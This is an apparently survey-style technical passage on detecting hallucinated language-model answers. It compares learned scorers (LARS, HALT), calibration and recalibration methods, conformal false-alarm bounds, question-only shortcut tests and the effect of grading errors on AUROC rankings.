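When no reference answers exist, a language model can label the training data from its own knowledge. Yaldiz and colleagues tried this with answers from Llama 3 8B. Asking Llama 3 70B directly whether an answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.746, while LARS trained on those same judgements reached 0.837. When Llama 3 8B judged its own answers, the figures were 0.635 and 0.809. LARS can outperform the model that labelled its training data because many of that model's mistakes are scattered and partly cancel out in training. LARS would still learn any mistake that the model makes consistently.

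LARS's performance on unfamiliar questions depends on how much they differ from its training questions. The table gives AUROCs for single answers from Llama 3 8B. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the fourth column shows LARS's score after training on the other dataset. For GSM8K and WebQA, another set of short factual questions, it shows the score after training on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

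| Test questions | Length-normalised | Best hand-written formula | LARS, other training set | LARS, same training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.824 | 0.872 |
| Natural Questions | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.794 |
| WebQA | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.713 | – |
| GSM8K | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |

When LARS is trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, it loses a few points but still beats the formulas. On arithmetic, it loses that lead. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the answers, which are mostly names in trivia and numbers in GSM8K. They also state that LARS without arithmetic training still beats the other formulas on GSM8K for every model except Llama 3 8B. Their main table does not quite support this, because TokenSAR leads by 0.003 for Gemma-7b and 0.001 for Llama2-13b, though the methods are practically level for those two models.

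Transfer between models works better. A version of LARS trained on answers from Llama2-7b scored 0.836 on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.874 for one trained on Llama 3's own answers. The loss was larger for Gemma-7b, where training on Llama 3's answers gave 0.783 and training on Gemma's own gave 0.831, but both scores were well above the best formula's 0.688.

LARS may not be able to handle long responses, because RoBERTa accepts only fairly short texts and the special tokens double the length of the answer. Developers also cannot see why LARS gave an answer a low score, which is easy with a weighted average of four or five inputs.

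### HALT, and pooling inside a trained network

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) presents a scorer that uses only log-probabilities, not the text. For each position in an answer, it takes the log-probabilities of 20 tokens, which are the token in the text and its most likely alternatives. It adds five hand-written features, including the entropy of these candidates and the entropy of the alternatives alone. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions and produces a vector for each position. A pooling layer combines these vectors into one, and the last layer uses it to compute the probability of a hallucination.

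The pooling layer uses a fixed rule: it ranks the positions by the size of their vectors, keeps the top 15% and averages them. Shapiro and colleagues compared this top-*q* pooling with three alternatives by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for correct ones. Learned attention pooling, in which the network learns how much weight to give each position, scored 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Averaging all positions scored 1.8 points lower than top-*q* pooling, and taking the maximum scored 2.4 points lower.

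This result is weak evidence about whether fixed rules beat learned ones. HALT pools over positions within one answer, not over candidate answers or competing tokens. It also pools vectors from a trained network, which can learn to produce large vectors where the evidence is strongest. The difference is only 0.6 points, and Shapiro and colleagues measured it on the validation set they used to choose the 15%. Changing that percentage alone moved the score by up to 0.8 points. At most, the experiment shows that a simple pooling layer was good enough here.

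Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence on whether networks learn pooling rules. HALT reached a macro-F1 of 0.616 with only the 20 raw log-probabilities at each position, 0.638 with only the five hand-written features, and 0.670 with both. The network could in principle have computed all five features from the raw values, but it evidently did not fully learn them from about 60,000 labelled responses. Supplying entropy and similar scores as inputs is therefore worthwhile even when the classifier is flexible enough to compute them itself.

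Shapiro and colleagues also trained two ordinary classifiers on summary statistics of each response. Logistic regression scored 0.430, and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, scored 0.418. They conclude that the order of the probabilities carries much of the signal. HALT did score much higher, but both classifiers fell below the 0.507 that they report for weighted random guessing. The test was unusually hard because the classifiers were trained on four kinds of task and tested on ten, with a single threshold for all of them. Since both did worse than guessing, the results are not useful for judging whether trees or logistic regression suit these scores better.

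HALT transfers poorly between models. The score of the version trained on log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.670 to 0.540, close to random guessing, when it was applied to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B. LARS transfers better, probably in part because it uses the text, which means the same thing whichever model wrote it, whereas each model has its own typical levels of confidence.

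Retraining HALT for a new model takes only 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU and requires no new labels. Shapiro and colleagues run existing labelled responses through the new model and record the probability it assigns to each token. The drawback is that most of those responses came from other systems, so the network mostly learns from the probabilities a model assigns to mistakes it did not generate. A model will usually assign higher probabilities to its own mistakes.

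## Choosing the threshold for flagging an answer

A combined score, whether from a fixed rule or a learned one, ranks answers by how trustworthy they look. Flagging answers also requires a threshold, and AUROC doesn't help choose one. The right threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

### Why the error rate matters

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fabricated answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers at two error rates.

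| | 5% fabricated | 30% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 of 950 | 70 of 700 |
| Total flags | 135 | 310 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 77% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both columns. At the lower error rate most flags are wrong, simply because there are so many more correct answers to flag by mistake. The share of flags that are right is the precision. If π is the share of answers that are fabricated, *r* the share of those that the detector catches (its recall) and *f* the share of correct answers it flags, then

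$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When errors are rare, a stricter threshold can be worth the lost recall. With a threshold that cut recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, the detector in the left column would raise only 49 flags, and 30 of them (61%) would be right.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of six detection methods, gives an extreme example of thresholds failing to transfer between datasets. The hallucination rate was 93% for science questions and 2.5% for commonsense questions. Thresholds tuned for F1 where hallucinations were common had an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense questions, barely above the 0.05 or so from flagging every answer. That score is imprecise because only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers were hallucinations, but it is fairly clearly low because of the difference in hallucination rates.

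If the score is a reliable probability, the threshold follows from the costs. Let *e* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *c*_m the cost of missing an error and *c*_f the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper on average when *e* × *c*_m exceeds (1 − *e*) × *c*_f, which rearranges to

$$e > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag every answer with more than a 10% estimated chance of being wrong. This threshold only works if answers with a 10% estimate are wrong about one time in ten.

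### Recalibrating a pooled score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from that ideal. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n*_b in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\big|$$

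Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a mean score of 0.90 and 75% of them are correct, while the other 40 have a mean score of 0.60 and 55% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A score can have a low ECE without being useful. If a model is right 70% of the time, giving every answer a score of 0.70 produces an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus the variation in correctness that remains among answers with the same score.

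Recalibration needs labelled answers, preferably ones that played no part in fitting the rule. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin, so the scores around 0.90 in the example become 0.75. Linear scaling, a relative of the older Platt scaling, fits two constants *a* and *b*:

$$q = \sigma\Big(a + b \log\frac{s}{1-s}\Big)$$

With *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.8, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.68. Linear scaling keeps the answers in the same order if *b* is positive, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Histogram binning creates ties, and it can reverse the order if a higher bin contains more errors. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never falls as the score rises.

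The estimated probability that an answer is correct is valid only for the error rate in the data used to fit it. For example, an answer might have an estimated 80% chance of being correct, based on data in which 30% of answers were wrong. If only 5% are wrong in use, and the scores of correct and wrong answers are each distributed as before, we multiply the odds of 4 to 1 by (0.95/0.05)/(0.70/0.30), or about 8.1, which raises the estimate to 97%.

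Recalibration also puts different scores on a common scale before they are pooled. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) combined 19 scores using 100 labelled answers. They tested two models on TriviaQA and GSM8K and measured PRR, the gain from discarding the least certain answers.

| Combination | Mean PRR, four tests |
|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 0.603 |
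| Average after standardising each score | 0.725 |
| Best single score | 0.740 |
| Linear model on scores recalibrated by isotonic regression | 0.765 |
| Decision tree on the same recalibrated scores | 0.450 |

Standardising subtracts each score's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which requires no correctness labels. Standardising closes most of the gap to the best single score, and nobody would know in advance which score that is. The tree's failure is unsurprising, since it had 19 inputs and only 100 examples.

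### Calibrated scores on a fixed budget

In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) combined recalibration and pooling in one procedure. The models they tested, such as Mistral-7B, are now old, but the pattern in the results is still useful. On TriviaQA, recalibration changed three of their scores as follows, where the agreement score compares the answer with ten further samples.

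| Score | Brier before | Brier after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.247 | 0.182 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.536 | 0.203 | 0.354 | 0.689 |
| Agreement | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.802 | 0.801 |

Recalibration improved length-normalised probability the most by correcting its misleading scale, but the score still carried almost no information about which answers were correct. About 68.9% of the answers were correct, so a detector that called every answer correct would have the same accuracy, and a constant estimate of 0.689 would have a Brier score of 0.214. Agreement needed hardly any correction.

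Valentin and colleagues combined the scores by converting them to log odds and fitting a logistic regression. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy from 80.1% for the best single score to 85.9%. The gain was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points on three other datasets, which came with ready-made answers and so had no agreement scores. Random forests and boosted trees did not improve significantly on logistic regression. Valentin and colleagues say that the method needs relatively little labelled data, but they used 80% of each dataset for calibration, which is over 14,000 answers for TriviaQA, so their experiments don't show how it performs with a few hundred.

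Computing every score for every answer takes many language model calls, so the paper also sets a limit on the total number of calls and selects the set of scores with the lowest validation loss within that limit. About ten scores give only around a thousand possible sets, and fitting a logistic regression to every set took 1.8 seconds in total.

On TriviaQA, a combination limited to five calls matched the accuracy of the agreement score based on ten samples (0.801), with a slightly worse Brier score, but fell well short of the full combination. On the other three datasets, two or three calls were enough to match the full combination. In a test with answers from the larger Mixtral-8x7B, agreement plus P(True) did as well with three calls as agreement alone did with nine. When calls are limited, combining different kinds of scores that each need few calls therefore seems better than drawing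 more samples. The formula for total calls needs changing before use, because it adds up the calls for each score separately and so counts samples twice when two agreement scores could share them.

### Calibration within groups of questions

A score can be perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every kind of question. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and academic citations. Suppose it gives every answer a score of 0.80, and it is right 95% of the time on capitals and 65% on citations. With equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time overall, so the ECE is 0. But a threshold of 0.75 would accept all the citation answers, 35% of which are wrong.

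Multicalibration requires the score to match the share of correct answers at each score level within every group. The groups can overlap, since a question can be about mathematics and also require high-school knowledge. They can come from clustering the questions by meaning or from asking a language model yes/no questions about each one. Because of the overlaps, correcting one group can disturb another, so the basic algorithm works in rounds:

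1. It rounds all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For every group and grid value, it computes the gap between the score and the share of correct answers.
3. It finds the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by the number of answers, and shifts those scores by the gap.
4. It repeats this until all the remaining gaps are small.

Some combinations contain very few answers, so the algorithm easily fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting larger sets, such as all scores below 0.6 in a group, and by stopping once the error on separate validation answers no longer falls.

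They tested the methods on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and reported the squared calibration error for each of 16 topics. Averaged over the topics, the error was 0.091 before calibration, 0.027 after linear scaling and 0.023 after their improved multicalibration. Linear scaling, which fits two constants and uses no groups, thus accounted for about 94% of the improvement. Multicalibration helped some topics more. In security, for example, the error fell from 0.038 with linear scaling to 0.024. The "miscellaneous" topic ended up with a slightly higher error than before calibration. Linear scaling is a sensible first step, and groups are worth adding when large differences between them are likely and each has enough labels.

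### Bounding the false-alarm rate

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) sets a limit on false alarms and flags a question if its scores would be unusual for a question that the model answers reliably. This method does not estimate a probability. The scores include several versions of semantic entropy and the word overlap between sampled answers, all arranged so that a higher value means more uncertainty.

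1. The program samples 20 answers to each calibration question, compares them with the reference answer and keeps the questions with at least 18 correct answers. The standard calibration set has 1,000 of these.
2. It computes all *K* scores for each question in the set.
3. For a new question, it converts each score *t*_j into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration questions with a score at least as high:

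$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{ij} \ge t_j\}}{1 + n}$$

4. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the question if, for any *j*, the *j*-th lowest satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\,H_K} \times \frac{j}{K}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$$

Here *n* is the number of calibration questions, *s*_ij is score *j* for calibration question *i*, α is the permitted false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin. With five scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 0, the limits are 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. If a question has p-values of 0.020, 0.023, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.45, the program flags it because the third is below its limit of 0.026, even though the lowest two exceed theirs. The three fairly unusual scores are enough together, and a single p-value of 0.005 would also be enough. Dividing by *H*_K, which is 2.28 for five scores, allows for the relationship between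 the scores, which all describe the same 20 answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α. This guarantee requires a sufficiently large calibration set or a larger ε. For five scores, 1,000 calibration questions, and α and δ both at 0.10, the paper's condition gives an ε of about 2.8. This divides every limit by almost four, so the question in the example would no longer raise a flag.

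#### What the guarantee assumes

The questions that the model answers reliably in use must resemble those in the calibration set. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a system that uses the same kind of p-value to check claims made by AI agents that run energy systems. It states the condition formally as exchangeability between the calibration scores and the score of a new correct claim, meaning that their order carries no information. Because scores differ between types of claim, the system computes p-values separately for six types.

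A flag counts as a false alarm here only if the model answers the question correctly at least 18 times in 20. If the model is right 12 times in 20, a flag on one of its correct answers is not a false alarm. The bound therefore does not apply to correct answers in general, as the 10% in the opening example did.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed errors, such as the self-consistent ones described earlier. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the reverse method, which calibrates on hallucinated answers to guarantee a minimum recall but puts no bound on false alarms.

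#### Results at a 10% false-alarm rate

The table shows the percentage of questions with hallucinated answers that each method caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The first three rows are averages over four models, and the GSM8K row is an average over two. The best and worst single scores are chosen separately for each model.

| Questions | Multiple testing | Best single score | Worst single score |
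|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 74.8 | 70.8 | 38.8 |
| CoQA | 75.3 | 73.2 | 38.7 |
| TriviaQA | 87.3 | 86.6 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 48.3 | 0.5 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B only | 40.7 | 58.1 | 1.4 |

On the first three sets, the combination caught at least as many hallucinations as the best single score for every model. It did much worse than the best score on GSM8K and with Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model. Li and colleagues explain that longer answers differ in wording and intermediate steps even when they reach the same conclusion, so most of the agreement scores failed. Each useless score adds false alarms and makes the limits for the others stricter.

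A plain average of the scores caught 73.4% of hallucinations on HaluEval, only 1.4 points less than multiple testing. But with Qwen3-4B, the average caught 4.7%. Multiple testing seems most useful when some scores fail badly and nobody knows which.

These percentages come from thresholds at which the measured false-alarm rate was 10%, which makes the methods comparable. The thresholds that come with the guarantee are stricter and would usually catch fewer hallucinations. In the test sets, between 48% and 88% of the questions counted as hallucinated. A detector that catches 75% of hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 95% when 70% of questions are hallucinated, but 28% when only 5% are.

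Multiple testing lies between fixed and learned rules. It fits no weights, so it cannot learn that one score is better than another, but it needs graded data. Li and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, and the test itself runs in under 0.1 seconds, but collecting the calibration set takes much more work. Llama-2-13B answered only 27% of TriviaQA questions reliably, so finding 1,000 reliably answered questions takes about 3,600 questions with reference answers and 73,000 sampled answers. The trained scorer LARS needed fewer labelled questions to beat the hand-written formulas. Calibration would take considerably less work for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

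### When the questions or prompts change

All these thresholds depend on calibration data that resembles the questions in use. Bakman and colleagues measured how far recall misses its target when the two differ. They used 500 answers to choose a threshold for each target recall from 0 to 1, applied the thresholds to 1,000 test answers and averaged the absolute difference between target and actual recall. The table shows this average difference for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds chosen on three question sets.

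| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With an error of 0.255, a threshold meant to catch 80% of hallucinations could well catch only 55%. Only four of the 19 scores had errors below 0.10 in every test: semantic entropy, MARS and two versions of a score based on how far apart the sampled answers are.

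LARS had some of the worst results. With GPT-4o-mini, its recall error reached 0.289 on TriviaQA with thresholds from GSM8K, and 0.395 on GSM8K with thresholds from TriviaQA. LARS was trained on data from all three question sets, so unfamiliar questions cannot be the reason. One possible explanation is that LARS adjusts its scores to the difficulty of the questions. Wrong answers on an easy set would then get fairly high scores, and catching the same share of them would require a different threshold. A large recall error therefore does not prove that a score is badly calibrated or ranks answers poorly.

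Thresholds chosen on TriviaQA itself were usually accurate to within 0.05 for Llama-3-8B, but for GPT-4o-mini they were nearly always off by 0.05 or more. Recall can only be measured on wrong answers, and a stronger model produces fewer of them. If 100 of 500 answers are wrong, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. If only 25 are wrong, the standard error is 8 points. A calibration set therefore needs enough wrong answers, however many answers it has in total.

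A cautious threshold can still meet its limit on a different dataset. *CARE* (2026) applies a related method to omissions in medical summaries, with a 15% limit on the violation rate. When thresholds set on one dataset were used on another, the rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept the rate well below the limit on the original data, which left room for it to rise. They were no longer efficient on the new data, though, and *CARE* recommends recalibrating for each new domain.

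Bakman and colleagues also altered the prompts. Adding one or two typing errors, or three earlier questions and answers as in a chat, made little difference to most scores. Text designed to make the model more confident had a larger effect, lowering PRR on several datasets, especially for scores based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini. Agreement scores were less affected. This matters wherever users or outside documents supply part of the prompt. Detommaso and colleagues state that their calibration guarantees don't hold for prompts written to defeat them, and the false-alarm bound of multiple testing doesn't hold for such prompts either, because they no longer resemble the calibration questions.

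## Checking what a learned rule has learned

A trained detector can have a high AUROC without learning anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose a model answers 90% of geography questions correctly but only 10% of history questions, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A detector that only recognises the topic, and gives every geography answer the same high score and every history answer the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either topic, and it has no basis for scoring an answer to a chemistry question.

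Seo and colleagues call such patterns question-side shortcuts and devised a test for them. Faulty labels cause a related problem, because a classifier learns to predict the grader's verdict, which may be wrong.

### How a question gives away the result

Topic is the most obvious shortcut. On ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B tends to answer nearly all or nearly none of the questions in a domain correctly. The type of question matters too, since guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. On Mintaka, the model answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of numerical ones. Seo and colleagues also list questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and opinion questions with no correct answer.

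These patterns are useful when users ask the same mix of questions as the training set contains, because the topic is then evidence about the risk of an error. But such shortcuts fail when the mix changes, and they always fail for exceptions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on the topic would flag its correct answers about Lincoln.

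### The question-only test

Nobody can list every shortcut in a dataset, so Seo and colleagues measure their combined effect with a detector that has no access to the answering model. A text encoder, sBERT, turns each question into a vector, and a network with the same design as their hidden-state detector learns to predict from this vector whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters and presumably stores few facts, so the network has to rely on the topic, type and wording of the question.

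On ParaRel, this question-only detector reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for the detector that reads LLaMA's hidden states. On the five other question sets it scored between 0.667 and 0.701, so an AUROC of 0.70 on those sets is no evidence that a trained detector uses the model's own knowledge. The larger LLaMA-3-70B gave similar results on ParaRel, with 0.860 for the question alone and 0.899 for the hidden states.

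An experiment by Orgad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the last token of the question. On TriviaQA it scored 0.76 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.77 for Llama3-8b-instruct, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for a probe on the exact answer tokens. Much of the score is therefore available before the model begins to answer. However, activations at that point can reflect both the question and the model's knowledge, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

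### What the subtraction measures

To estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the model's own knowledge, Seo and colleagues subtract one AUROC from the other:

$$\text{remainder} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{hidden states}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{question only}}$$

On ParaRel, the remainder is 0.888 − 0.826, or 0.062. This estimate depends on three assumptions:

1. The small encoder captures the same information about the question as the hidden states do. If it misses something, such as how many steps a question requires, the subtraction wrongly credits that information to the model's self-knowledge.
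2. The encoder has no information about what the answering model knows. This is doubtful for well-known names, because an embedding may reflect how common a name is, and language models generally know more about common names.
3. The two contributions add up. AUROC does not work this way, since a useless detector scores 0.5 and two useless detectors would add up to a perfect 1.

The maximum score of 1 also limits the remainder, which could not exceed 0.174 on ParaRel even with a perfect detector. If the question and the model's knowledge predict the same errors, the subtraction attributes all of the overlap to the question. It is safest to read the remainder as a useful measure of the gain over a question-only baseline, not as a measure of self-knowledge.

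Seo and colleagues do not apply the subtraction to detectors that use only confidence scores. They argue that a single number can hold very little information about a question's topic or type, so there is no comparable question-side part to remove. The top-*n* mean with the one-word prompt scored 0.692 on ParaRel, and the subtraction would leave a meaningless remainder of −0.134.

Confidence scores can still detect hallucinations partly by reflecting the type of question. A yes/no question concentrates the probability on two tokens, which raises the score, and the model is also more likely to answer it correctly. One way to check for this effect is to remove such questions. On Mintaka, removing the yes/no and numerical questions hardly changed the AUROC of the top-*n* mean (0.721 before and 0.720 after). On HotpotQA, removing the questions that compare two options lowered the AUROC from 0.777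 to 0.738, so some of the top-*n* mean's performance there depended on the question type.

### Results on unfamiliar topics

Seo and colleagues also changed the question sets to weaken the shortcuts. On Mintaka, they removed the yes/no and numerical questions, trained on books, films, music and sport, and tested on the remaining topics, such as history and politics. They divided the topics of Explain in the same way. On ParaRel, they trained on 15 domains and tested on 16 others. The table shows the resulting AUROCs. "Fusion" is the network that combines hidden states with first-token probabilities. Both fusion and the top-*n* mean use the one-word prompt here.

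| Questions and model | Question only | Top-*n* mean | Hidden states | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka, 8B | 0.616 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| Mintaka, 70B | 0.588 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| ParaRel, 8B | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.761 |
| ParaRel, 70B | 0.533 | 0.745 | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| Explain, 8B | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| Explain, 70B | 0.577 | 0.595 | 0.666 | 0.687 |

The hidden-state detector's score dropped the most after the change. On ParaRel with the 8B model, it fell from 0.888 to 0.703, while the top-*n* mean rose from 0.692 to 0.731. The hidden-state detector had led by almost 0.20 and now trailed slightly. The new test questions may be easier to rank, so the top-*n* mean's rise does not show that this fixed rule works better on unfamiliar topics.

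On short questions, the top-*n* mean beat the hidden-state detector in all four tests. It beat fusion in two and lost to it in two, and their averages are nearly equal, at 0.739 for the top-*n* mean and 0.737 for fusion. The two methods differ by less than 0.01 on Mintaka. The differences on ParaRel are larger, and they favor the top-*n* mean for one model and fusion for the other. With about 14,000 test questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these larger differences, but each result comes from a single split of the domains, and another split might well reverse them.

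For short factual questions on topics missing from the training data, a fixed rule with one tuned constant did about as well as a network with over 400,000 parameters. These results do not show that fixed rules generalise better overall. The prompt was also essential, because the 8B model's top-*n* mean scored only 0.595 on ParaRel's new domains with the normal prompt.

On long explanations, the learned detectors stayed ahead by 0.06 to 0.09, and the top-*n* mean barely beat the question-only detector. No detector scored above 0.70. The remainder for the 8B model's hidden states also fell, from 0.153 on familiar topics to 0.067 on new ones. Much of what the detector had learned about explanations therefore did not carry over to new topics.

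Seo and colleagues report a larger remainder on the changed sets and take this as a sign that detectors then make more use of the model's own information. For the 8B model's hidden states, the remainder rose from 0.062 to 0.128 on ParaRel and from 0.104 to 0.178 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.104 to 0.112 on Mintaka. (The paper lists 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, but both come to 0.104 when calculated from its AUROCs.) Part of the increase may be mechanical, since a lower question-only score leaves a larger gap to the maximum score. The remainder also depends on the measure. In accuracy, it was only 0.003 on HotpotQA without comparison questions, with 0.763 for the hidden-state detector and 0.760 for the question-only detector.

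### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing only answers to the same question removes the effect of the question more directly. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, had each model generate ten answers per question. Their within-question AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question that the detector ranks in the right order. A detector that uses only the question gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

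HARP is a trained detector that reads the last layer's activations. It was tested on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.775 over all answers and 0.678 among answers to the same question. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the figures were 0.799 and 0.827. The share of a detector's performance that comes from differences between questions therefore varies a lot between datasets, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

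The measure excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it does not cover self-consistent errors. It also cannot assess semantic entropy or any other score that is the same for all answers to a question.

HARP's published code splits the data so that answers to the same question end up in both the training and the test set. Sharma and colleagues also tested HARP with all answers to a question kept in the same set, which lowered its AUROC by between 0.04 and 0.13 in eight combinations of model and dataset.

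Answers can also contain shortcuts, and comparing answers to the same question does not remove them. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to check answers in the HaluEval benchmark against a source text. Deleting the source text from the test inputs lowered its F1 on question answering only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the classifier hardly relied on that text. The paper suggests that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers. Length may be another clue, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade answers, found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

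### Errors in the labels

Every AUROC also depends on the labels. When an answer key lists only one of several correct answers, as it does for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, many of the model's correct answers are marked wrong. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to flag every question about someone's field of work. It will score well on the test set because the test labels contain the same mistake, but its score would fall if the key were completed. Seo and colleagues found the same problem in SimpleQuestions, where one question asks for "a TV action show" but the key lists only one title. Mintaka largely avoids the problem by including enough detail in each question that only one answer fits.

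Random labelling errors are less misleading. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows that if a grader flips each label with probability *p*, independently of the answer, the expected AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 appears to have 0.78, and one with 0.75 appears to have 0.70, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks. These figures are exact only when correct and wrong answers are equally common. If 5% of answers are wrong, flipping 10% of the labels means that about two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are correct, and the first detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.61. A model that makes few mistakes therefore needs much more careful grading.

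Errors that the grader and the detector share can change how detectors rank. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such errors bias the AUROC. Their main example is answer length. Sequence probability falls with length, so if the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, a detector based on sequence probability gets a higher AUROC by predicting the grader's mistakes.

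Grading by word overlap has exactly this fault. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then combines its share of the answer (precision) and its share of the reference (recall) into an F1. For the reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac16 \times 1}{\tfrac16 + 1} \approx 0.29$$

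This is just below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the answer counts as a hallucination. The rule also makes the opposite mistake, passing "The Treaty of Rome" at 0.75 because it shares three of its four words with "The Treaty of Paris". Nguyen and colleagues used the 0.3 threshold in their tests of PRO, which is another reason to treat small differences in those results with caution.

### How regrading changes the rankings

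*The Illusion of Progress* graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Eigenscore and eRank measure how widely the model's internal activations spread. The figures are mean AUROCs over the three datasets.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
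|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |

With ROUGE labels, eRank came first for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first for both. The largest single change was in perplexity's score with Mistral on NQ-Open, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score.

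Length explains part of the change. Eigenscore and eRank had correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 with answer length, so they benefited when ROUGE marked long answers wrong. Perplexity does not fit this explanation. Its correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama, where it lost nothing under the judge, and −0.42 for Mistral, where it lost the most.

Human annotators also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They confirmed 74% of the hallucinations the judge had flagged but only 40% of those ROUGE had flagged. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers.

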